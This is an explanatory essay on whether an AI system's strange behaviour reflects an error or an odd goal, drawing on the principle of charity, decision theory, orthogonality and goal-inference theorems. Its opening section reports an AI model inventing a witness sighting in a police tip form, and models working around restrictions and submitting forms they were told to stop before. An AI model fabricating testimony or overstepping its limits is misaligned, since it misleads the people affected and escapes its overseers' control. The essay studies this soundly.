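# Error or strange goals: charitable presumptions in interpreting AI behavior

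## Beliefs, goals and the charitable reading of strange behavior

People usually explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants. Someone who acts strangely may want something peculiar, or may want something ordinary and have a fact wrong. With other people, nearly everyone looks for the factual mistake first. Philosophers discuss this habit as the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter should presume the other person's beliefs and desires are largely reasonable. AI systems now act on their own for long stretches, and sometimes they act strangely. The people who investigate them face the same choice of explanations, but it is less clear that they are justified in looking for a mistake first.

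### A false tip and two explanations

On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model sold by Anthropic, submitted a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a perpetrator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the episode among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

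According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), nobody had asked the model to send a tip. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, the tip went to spam, and no one at the department read it until Anthropic got in touch in October.

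One explanation is that the model had an odd goal, meaning a final goal that people would find pointless or unintelligible. It may have wanted a false sighting on file, or wanted forms to go through, for no further reason. The other explanation is that the model had an ordinary goal, one that people commonly have or that somebody openly assigned to it, and made an error. It may have wanted to finish its task but mistaken the form for a place to put sample text, or never worked out that a detective might read what it sent.

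Anthropic leans towards the second. It wrote that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, but that this view may change with further analysis. This explanation mostly concerns the model's goal. It leaves the error rather vague, since the phrase would fit both a model that believed the form was fake and one that never considered whether it was. The false belief is more specific in a related test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step, and that in several cases Claude submitted the form because it expected one more confirmation page. Anyone who has bought something online can see how that belief might arise.

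However, a model with an ordinary goal can behave strangely without being mistaken about the facts. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A persistent model gives too little weight to limits that people expected it to respect, but its beliefs may be accurate and its goal may be simply to finish the task. Investigators who rule out a strange goal therefore still have to show that the model was mistaken about something.

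The diagnosis affects what to do next. If the model misjudged the form, then telling it that the form leads to a real police inbox should change its behavior. If it wanted a false sighting on file, the same information would help it. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a sensible precaution on either explanation. It also said it was modifying its training, and there the cause matters more, because training against the wrong one may leave the right one in place. (None of this bears on how serious the act was. The police objected to a system presenting invention as a witness's knowledge, and that objection stands whatever the model believed.)

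### How beliefs and desires explain action

Suppose Maria is waiting for a bus to visit her brother in hospital. She wants to see him for its own sake, so the visit is a final goal. Catching the bus is an instrumental goal because she wants it only as a means of getting there. If her brother phoned to say he was already home, she would no longer want to catch the bus.

Her desire explains why she is standing there only if she also believes that a bus is coming. Beliefs come in degrees, and her credence (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that the bus will come might be 0.9. Desires come in degrees too, and her utility for an outcome is a number for how much she wants it. Suppose a full visit has a utility of 10 for her and missing the visit has a utility of 0. She could also walk, which would certainly get her there, but late, for a shortened visit with a utility of 6.

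The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that the action would lead to it:

EU(action) = Σ credence(outcome, given the action) × utility(outcome)

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and walking has an expected utility of 6, so she waits. Had her credence in the bus been below 0.6, walking would have been better. Only the comparison between her options explains her choice. The particular numbers mean little because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If all three utilities were multiplied by three and then increased by seven, she would still wait.

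This can be a fair account of Maria even if she does no arithmetic. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) described decision theory, without its frills, as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". He thought it spells out what people already assume when they explain what someone did by what she wanted and believed. To explain an action is to find beliefs and desires under which it was at least as good a bet as the alternatives.

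It is Sunday, and Maria waits forty minutes for a bus that does not run on Sundays. She has a false belief about the schedule, but nothing is wrong with her goal or with how she weighed her options. Other kinds of error would also have stranded her. She might have read the timetable correctly but drawn a faulty inference from it, forgetting that a public holiday counts as a Sunday. Or she might have known which stop she needed but, through a slip in carrying out her plan, stood on the wrong side of the road.

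### The paperclip maximizer and the orthogonality thesis

The same calculation works with an odd goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It might study metallurgy, earn money or keep its promises, but only as a means to more paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents it alongside two similar imaginary AIs, one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants only to calculate the decimal places of pi.

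Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine could want paperclips for their own sake without being stupid or broken. He imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty with the job. They would remember to eat in the meantime, and they would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for plans that yield a lot. These questions are factual, and their answers don't depend on whether anyone is paying, so the machine can ask them too and plan just as well. Paperclips are an instrumental goal for the people and a final goal for the machine, but the two might behave much alike.

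Bostrom calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ...". In other words, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He concedes some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

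Bostrom draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still have no desire to act on them. Bostrom thinks this view supports his thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it, because even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

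One could object that wanting only paperclips is itself a mistake. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and does not need to, since the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. The same distinction between goals and competence matters when interpreting behavior. An error here means a false belief, a faulty inference or a slip, and a paperclip maximizer may make none of these. It need not be wrong about cars to melt one down for paperclips, so correcting its beliefs would give it no reason to stop.

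The orthogonality thesis thus rules out one easy argument for the charitable explanation, namely that a system is too clever to want anything so pointless. It is not a claim about how often clever systems will have pointless goals, and it does not imply that every capable system has goals in the familiar sense. Bostrom allows that such a system might be built so differently from people that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

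### Working out a mind from scratch

Philosophers studied the general problem long before AI agents existed. Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without assuming any of it at the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the idea from W. V. Quine's work on translation, through Donald Davidson, to David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. In Lewis's version, the interpreter knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the forces on his particles and what he would do in other circumstances, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis used this all-knowing interpreter to dramatize the question of how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones, to the extent that they do, and did not intend it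 as practical advice.

Starting "from scratch" rules out even descriptions of behavior that presuppose an intention. Lewis counts the movement of Karl's fingers as behavior, but not his signing a check, because calling it signing already implies something about what Karl intends. In the Philadelphia case, we can likewise say that a model produced some text and submitted a form. If we say that it lied to the police, or that it produced example content, we have already chosen between explanations.

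Behavior described so sparely fits many combinations of belief and desire, so an interpreter needs some principle for choosing among them. Charity is one such principle. Lewis summarizes it by saying that Karl should be interpreted as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". The interpreter has only his or her own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and desire, so the principle, read strictly, would make everyone a copy of the interpreter. Lewis therefore allows for understandable error by having the interpreter give Karl even the false beliefs that the interpreter would have formed with Karl's evidence and training.

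Maria's neighbor, watching from a window, applies all this without thinking about it. He supposes that she has forgotten the Sunday timetable, though a final goal of standing next to poles on Sundays would also explain why she is there. He knows that people who ride a bus all week often forget the Sunday timetable, and he might easily do so himself, but he has never met anyone who wanted to stand next to a pole for its own sake. The pole theory also doesn't explain why she keeps looking up the road and checking her watch. He can test his explanation by going down and telling her about the timetable. If she thanks him and sets off on foot for the hospital, that is about as good a confirmation as everyday life provides that she was waiting for a bus and had the timetable wrong.

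A neighbor who sees someone waiting for a bus that will never come is right to suppose error first. The principle of charity alone does not quite justify this, because it presumes both reasonable beliefs and reasonable desires, and the person waiting seems to lack one or the other. To decide which presumption to give up, the neighbor relies much less on kindness than on knowing which mistakes people make, what they want, and how they respond to correction. He has a lifetime of this knowledge, while an engineer reading an AI agent's log has only a few years' worth, about systems that learned in a very different way.

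Whether error should be the default explanation when an AI system does something strange depends on what actually goes wrong in the systems that companies build, and on how much of the neighbor's confidence can carry over to them. Orthogonality doesn't settle the question, since it concerns which minds are possible.

A further question is whether behavior could ever overturn such a presumption. Imagine a machine that has done nothing but make paperclips for years. An interpreter could say that it wants people to flourish, like any decent agent, and makes paperclips because it falsely believes that people need them. If the machine carries on after being told that people have plenty, the interpreter can add that it does not trust the messenger. If the interpreter can always propose another error, no behavior could count against the presumption. For behavior to overturn it, there must be something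 a paperclip maximizer would do that a well-meaning machine with false beliefs would not.

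## How the same behavior can fit a strange goal or a strange belief

Maria's neighbor could go downstairs and tell her about the timetable. If he had only a list of her choices, however long, he might still be unable to work out what she believed and what she wanted. Expected utility is a sum of credences multiplied by utilities, and different factors can give the same product. An interpreter can raise a credence, lower the matching utility and predict exactly the same choices.

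### Trading credence against utility

Dora runs a market stall and has to decide tonight whether to load umbrellas or ice cream. Umbrellas will bring in a profit worth 10 to her if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Ice cream will bring in nothing if it rains and a profit worth 6 to her if it stays dry. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, so umbrellas have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and ice cream has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. She loads the umbrellas.

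The man at the next stall has a different theory about her. He thinks she is 90% sure of rain and values money at five ninths of the usual amount on a wet day and five times the usual amount on a dry one. On his theory, the umbrella profit is worth about 5.56 to her and the ice cream profit 30. The expected utilities are 0.9 × 5.56 = 5 and 0.1 × 30 = 3, so he also predicts she will choose umbrellas.

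He could have picked almost any other credence. P(s) is Dora's credence in a state s (a way the world might turn out, such as rain), and U(s, x) is the utility to her of an outcome x in that state. An act's expected utility is Σ P(s) × U(s, x), where x is the act's outcome in each state.

Now take any other credences P′ that are above zero in exactly the same states, and set

U′(s, x) = U(s, x) × P(s) / P′(s)

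Each term in the new sum is P′(s) × U(s, x) × P(s) / P′(s). The P′(s) cancels, leaving the old term, P(s) × U(s, x). Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before, so the two theories always make the same predictions about what Dora will put on her stall. This remains true if she learns that some states are impossible, because the same terms drop out of both sums.

Dora's choices alone are no evidence against the neighboring stallholder's theory. Nobody would take the theory seriously, but that is because the forecast gives even odds and people don't usually value a coin nine times as much in dry weather as in wet.

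### What a representation theorem proves

Many decision theorists hoped to infer an agent's credences from its choices. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that the odds someone would accept in a bet show how probable that person thinks the outcome is. The hope rests on representation theorems, which start from constraints on an agent's preferences, meaning what it would choose from each pair of options. One common constraint is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet all the constraints, there are a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities rank the options as the agent does.

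The statistician Leonard Savage published the most famous of these theorems in 1954. He considered preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that nobody could offer. His theorem appears to yield a single probability function, along with a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. If so, Dora's choices would show that the neighboring stallholder is wrong after all.

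However, the probability function is unique only among representations in which utility doesn't depend on the state, so that a given profit is worth the same to Dora in any weather. The philosopher Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* why Savage's axioms do not guarantee this. One axiom requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and another requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. These exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to a sun hat in the rain and the reverse in the sun, but they allow someone for whom everything matters five times as much in the sun, since multiplying by five doesn't change the order. Both theories about Dora satisfy every axiom. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls the assumption of state-independence "devoid of behavioral content" and concludes that no one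 can test whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's real beliefs.

Baccelli takes an example from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues that makes the assumption look like a bookkeeping convention. Suppose that a euro will buy one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses, and that a voter values money in proportion to the amount. An analyst who pays in dollars finds her indifferent between $100 if the government wins and $100 if it loses, and infers that she has a credence of 1/2 in a win. An analyst who pays in euros finds her indifferent between €200 if it wins and €100 if it loses, and infers a credence of 1/3. Each analyst has assumed that the currency he pays in is worth the same to her whoever wins.

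Frank Ramsey tried to start from an event, perhaps a coin toss, that the agent does not care about in itself. Baccelli objects that this assumes what is in question, because no pattern of bets could show that the agent values each prize the same whichever way the coin lands.

Choices do reveal more when the agent can influence the state. Suppose Dora can seed the clouds at no cost, so that her credence in rain is 0.5 if she leaves them alone and 0.8 if she doesn't. A rival theory now needs one multiplier for rain (k) and one for dry weather (m) that work for both sets of credences, and the adjusted credences must still add up to 1 each time:

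0.5k + 0.5m = 1 and 0.8k + 0.2m = 1

The only solution is k = m = 1, which is the original theory. Baccelli proves a general version of this, building on work by the economist Jacques Drèze. He also shows that some agents who do not maximize expected utility are easier to interpret, such as a cautious agent who entertains several probability functions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Both results assume that the way utility depends on the state does not vary from act to act. Choices cannot establish this assumption either, so Baccelli considers the solution partial. The problem remains unsolved for an ordinary expected utility maximizer who has no influence over the states.

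### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory that does not separate states from outcomes. He assigned utilities to complete possible worlds and treated preferences as holding between propositions. How much an agent wants a proposition to be true is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by the agent's credence in each world. Jeffrey did not need to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, because each world already includes both.

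Two agents can have the same preferences even though their credences and utilities differ. One agent might think there are three possible worlds, one good, one middling and one bad, with a credence of 1/3 in each and utilities of 1, 0 and −1. A second agent has credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities of 2/3, 0 and −2. The two agents rank every proposition in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between "the world is middling" and "the world is either good or bad". The second agent is indifferent because it thinks the good world is three times as likely as the bad one, but dislikes the bad one three times as much as it likes the good one.

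An interpreter has less freedom to choose credences here than with Savage. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the ratio of new credence to old must follow a straight line when plotted against utility. In the example, the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for utilities of 1, 0 and −1. Two worlds that the agent values equally must therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. If the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the line must be flat, because a sloping line would make some credences negative. The credences are then unique. Few people would claim to know that a real agent's utilities are unlimited in both directions.

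### Do the numbers describe a mind?

Even a unique representation would not show that the agent really has those credences and utilities. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring an agent's degrees of belief and desire from justifying decision theory's claims about them, two problems that decision theorists often conflate. A theorem may help with measurement if we already know that someone maximizes expected utility, but it does not show that anyone does.

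Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that these preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example that replaces each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers aren't probabilities, but they keep the same order, and an agent with these numbers and a suitably different decision rule would make the same choices.

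Two representations of an agent may differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks which alternative representations are different psychological models and which are merely different notation. As Meacham and Weisberg read him, Zynda holds that only what all the representations share is real. On that view, an agent can find A more likely than B, but there is no fact about whether it finds A *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Hardly anyone needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one might take a moment's thought. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is much bigger in the first case.

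Meacham and Weisberg also deny that an agent is a maximizer just because it can be represented as one. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another example, Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would put her there, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe him. Meacham and Weisberg say that calling such a Holmes impossible is a further claim about how minds work, which needs its own support.

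They ask defenders of preference-based credence where that support would come from. If the claim is empirical, people's behavior counts against it. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although we would save $10 both times. A defender could say that shoppers get a special satisfaction from a steep discount. But then "utility" is just whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and it is no surprise that everyone maximizes it. If the claim is instead a definition, nobody can refute it, but credences in the defined sense may have little to do with what people believe, and someone whose preferences violate the constraints has no credences at all.

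The shopper's behavior could reflect an error or a strange goal. Expected utility theory allows for false beliefs but has no obvious way to represent faulty inferences or slips, so an interpreter who insists on treating the shopper as a maximizer has to explain confusion about percentages as a desire for percentages. Allowing for confusion is more realistic, but it makes the shopper's goal harder to identify, because almost any goal fits the behavior if the agent may pursue it badly enough.

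Other philosophers have tried to weaken or remove the link between credence and preference. David Christensen treats it as a norm, on which someone who is more confident of B than of A *ought* to prefer staking a prize on B. On this view, Holmes after the accident has real credences and is irrational for not acting on them. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm cannot show that credences should be probabilities, because any numbers in the same order would satisfy it. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), go further and treat credence as a basic concept that needs no definition in terms of preference. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain he is looking at but is indifferent among all outcomes. His choices reveal nothing about his credences, but he seems to have some.

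In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues that Lewis never tried to extract beliefs and desires from choices using a representation theorem, though critics sometimes say he did. Lewis also counted what an agent would do after receiving different evidence. Elliott's example is a man who is afraid of clowns but lives where the circus never comes. He never runs from a clown, but his fear consists partly in the fact that he would if he met one. Lewis expected more than one assignment of beliefs and desires to fit even when this hypothetical behavior was counted. Elliott thinks people usually draw the wrong lesson from the theorems, which give unique answers only under idealized conditions and so suggest that preferences often do not determine beliefs and desires.

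Elliott and the critics of preference-based credence seem to be right, because beliefs affect much besides choice. If Dora were 90% sure of rain, a dry morning would surprise her, and she might tell her sister to bring in the laundry. The stallholder could explain what she told her sister by adjusting Dora's utilities again, but it is harder to see how he could explain her surprise that way. So the rescaling result limits what choices can show, but it does not prove that both theories about Dora are equally true.

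### The clip factory and the clinic

Two hypothetical artificial agents each have enough money for one project, either a factory that would make 10 million paperclips or a clinic that would save 6 people. One agent values only paperclips. The other values only human lives, but has a credence of 0.9 that paperclips save them, at a rate of one life per million clips.

| | If clips save lives | If clips save nobody |
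|---|---|---|
| Factory | 10 million clips, 10 lives | 10 million clips, no lives |
| Clinic | no clips, 6 lives | no clips, 6 lives |

The clip agent counts utility in millions of clips, so the factory scores 10 and the clinic scores 0. It rightly believes, with near certainty, that clips save nobody, but this doesn't affect its choice. The life agent counts lives, and for it the factory has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while the clinic has 6. Both agents build the factory, the clip agent because of an odd goal and the life agent because of a false belief.

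The two agents would make many other decisions the same way. Suppose the factory is running and the remaining decisions affect only how many clips it makes, such as which wire to buy or whether to gamble on an untested machine. If the agents agree about how many clips each option is likely to produce, the life agent's expected lives are always 0.9 times the clip agent's expected clips in millions. Multiplying every utility by 0.9 only changes the unit, so the two agents will always make the same choice, even between gambles. A log of thousands of these decisions would fit both agents equally well.

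The rescaling result leaves open the possibility that some choice could separate the two agents. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a given state by the same positive number, so it never changes which outcome the agent prefers in that state. In the right-hand column of the table, the clip agent prefers the factory's outcome and the life agent prefers the clinic's, and no positive multiplier can reverse either preference. Rescaling the clip agent produces another clip agent. The new agent may be much more confident that clips save lives and care correspondingly less about clips if they do, but it still wants more clips in every state. The transformations that Jeffrey's theory allows cannot turn one agent into the other either, because they also preserve the order in which an agent ranks complete worlds.

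Rescaling does affect the life agent's mistake. We can give the agent a sensible credence of 0.01 that clips save lives if we also multiply the value of a life by 90 in the state where they do and by about 0.1 in the state where they don't. The factory's expected utility is still 9 (0.01 × 900), and the clinic's is still about 6 (0.01 × 540 + 0.99 × 0.606). The agent now has a very peculiar goal instead of a false belief: it cares almost 900 times as much about a life if paperclips turn out to be medically useful. We cannot tell which description is right from its choices between these projects, or any others with the same states and outcomes. An interpreter can therefore replace this agent's error with an odd goal, but not with the goal of maximizing paperclips.

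The original two agents would choose differently between some other options. If the clinic would save 12 people, the life agent builds the clinic and the clip agent still builds the factory. An interpreter who sees an agent turn down the better clinic can still claim that it values lives, by supposing that it expects every million clips to save two lives, and so expects the factory to save 18. But if the options are two factories with identical output, one of which would also save a bystander's life, beliefs about what clips do for people make no difference, because the number of clips is the same. The life agent picks the factory that saves the bystander, as long as it believes the bystander would be saved, and the clip agent has no preference.

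Savage's theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every option one could describe, including options like these. An investigator with a log sees only the choices the agent happened to face, and it may have faced all of them before it learned anything new about what clips are good for. If the agent spent that time running a clip factory, it may never have had to choose between two options that were equal in clips but unequal in lives.

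## Why the simplest explanation does not settle which reading is right

The choice involving the bystander separates the clip agent from the life agent only if each agent picks the option it thinks is better, and agents don't always do that. An interpreter who allows for bad reasoning and slips can say that an agent that let the bystander die was trying to save him but mixed up the factories.

That sounds like a feeble excuse. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't rule out such excuses just by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people act and infers what they want, usually so that it can help them. Most such methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann asked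 whether a machine could also account for people's systematic mistakes, by working out the goals and the mistakes together.

### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

Suppose an AI agent manages an office's paperclip supply. Each morning the cupboard is either full or empty, and the agent either orders clips or waits. It orders when the cupboard is full and waits when the cupboard is empty.

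The agent's policy, π, is the function from states to actions that describes this behavior: π(full) = order and π(empty) = wait. A reward function, R, describes what the agent wants by giving each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything that comes between wanting and doing, so false beliefs, faulty inferences and slips all belong to the planner, along with whatever the agent gets right. A planner and a reward function together explain the behavior if

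p(R) = π

One sensible explanation is that the agent has the ordinary goal it was assigned, keeping the office supplied with clips, but reads the stock gauge backwards. Its reward function gives −1 for ordering when the cupboard is full or waiting when it is empty, and 0 otherwise. Its planner picks the action that would be best if the cupboard were in the opposite state.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer complete knowledge of the policy, so the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Because a state can include everything that has happened so far, the policy also covers what the agent would do if someone told it about the gauge. The observer knows the result of every such experiment in advance, but still sees only behavior.

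The argument applies to any agent, because its definitions need only states, actions and functions between them. The agent could be a person, a language model or a vending machine. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Armstrong says that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality, "nor do any agent".

### Any goal fits any behavior

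For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. If the office agent had a planner that ignored its goals in this way, it would order on the same mornings whether it wanted paperclips, world peace or an empty cupboard.

Rescaling credences and utilities could not turn a clip agent into a life agent, because the rescaling kept the agent competent. If the agent need not be competent, any goal can fit its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "no free lunch" result, after similar theorems about learning without assumptions, and describe the proof as trivial.

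This has a practical consequence for a helper that knows only the office agent's policy and tries to get the agent whatever it wants. The helper's regret is the reward lost by following one policy when another would have been better. Whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with everything it knows. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals.

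### Three degenerate explanations

A planner that ignores its input is one of three very simple explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The table applies all three to the office agent and includes the misread gauge for comparison. The middle columns give the reward for each action.

| Explanation | Full: order | Full: wait | Empty: order | Empty: wait | What the planner picks |
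|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A fixed action for each state |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | The lowest reward |
| Misread gauge | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | The highest reward for the opposite state |

On the indifferent explanation, the agent wants nothing and follows a routine. The planner contains the entire policy, and the reward function is blank. A skeptic might describe a language model this way.

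Under the greedy explanation, the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, and it never makes a mistake. In the office, this means the agent wants clips delivered to full cupboards and withheld from empty ones, which is an odd goal. Any behavior can be explained this way by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. For the Philadelphia tip, the explanation would be that the model wanted to submit that form, with those words, on that night.

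The anti-greedy agent wants the opposite of what it does and always picks the worst option by its own standards. Here its goal matches the office's because the agent makes the wrong choice in both states. If the agent had done its job perfectly, the same method of interpretation would have produced an agent that hated keeping the office supplied but did so every day through incompetence.

This reversal works on any explanation, including reasonable ones. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If we reverse the misread-gauge explanation, we get an agent that wants full cupboards topped up, reads the gauge backwards, and then chooses the worst action for the state it thinks it is in. Choosing the worst action cancels out the reversed goal, so the agent places the same orders.

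### How little the bad explanations cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits some agent takes a million bits to write down. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs at most a million bits plus a short instruction to run the planner. Another short instruction builds any of the degenerate pairs from the policy. For the greedy pair, it is roughly "reward 1 for the policy's action, 0 for anything else, and pick the action with the highest reward". If these instructions take 300 bits in total, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,300 bits, and the 300 stays the same however complicated the agent is. Negating both the planner and the reward function also takes little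 extra code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which these instructions are short. This assumption seems mild, because picking the highest number from a list takes a few lines in most languages. However, someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the misread-gauge explanation and every rival explanation takes pages.

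Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent explanation is still as simple as before, and with a small change to how planners receive their input, the other two remain simple too. Penalizing only complicated goals favors the indifferent explanation, whose goal is blank, and penalizing only complicated planners favors the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complicated would exclude all three, but an interpreter could get around that by using the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

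### What is still a conjecture

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair is any further away. Although a difference of 300 bits is tiny next to a million, the usual way of turning program length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the reasonable pair were the simplest and a degenerate one took 300 bits more, Occam's razor would be enough to select the reasonable pair, with prior odds of 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor.

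Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest one, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. One argument is that human irrationality is intricate. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. In experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to get such differences right. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

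The complexity of human bias can't establish the conjecture by itself, because human behavior is complex too. A reasonable pair might be very long and still be the shortest way to generate what a person does. Physicists face a similar problem. They could explain the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists every event, but few of them worry that Occam's razor will lead them to that explanation. However, a physicist who can predict every experiment has most of what physics is for, while an interpreter who can predict every action still doesn't know what the agent wants.

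A better argument is that a reasonable pair of goal and decision process contains information that the behavior lacks. In *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a bidder at a chocolate auction hears an irrelevant number, 60 or 0, and then bids €10 more or €10 less than she otherwise would. She may be anchoring on the number, or she may be perfectly rational and have an odd goal, getting €10 worth of pleasure from naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. When the model adds a second bias, about the words "sweet" and "sour", six pairs produce identical bids, and choosing one takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that the bids don't supply.

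For a real person, the missing information would include how far each action falls short of the best available one in every situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the agent either never falls short or always falls short by the same amount. The reasonable pair has to give the correct shortfall in each case. If no short program can work out these shortfalls from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. In a review published with the paper by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called this a strong assumption that needed more rigorous support. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their explanation convincing and raised the score.

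The conjecture seems plausible for people, but it doesn't carry over to AI systems as automatically as the theorems do. The reasonable explanation of the office agent's behavior consists of a short goal and one error, which makes it about as simple as any other explanation in the table. Nobody knows how long the reasonable explanation would be for a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing.

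### Looking inside the agent

The theorems assume an observer who sees only the policy. Engineers can also read an AI system's code and record its internal activity, and an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how this might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her hand loses only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as though he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below half, she wants him to win. These conclusions hold only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that.

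Reading a machine's program may still not be enough to tell what the machine wants. Armstrong describes a machine programmed only to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The machine may want the first button pressed, with the switch interfering, or it may want the second pressed and need the switch to be able to do that. Or it may simply want whichever button it is pressing at the time.

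Real models are harder to interpret than Alice. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map it seemed to be using. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid. But with only four directions available, an imprecise reconstruction will make some bad moves look right by chance, and simple edits to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves. The researchers also took the model's goal from their own instructions, so their method can identify errors only once someone has settled what the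 agent wants.

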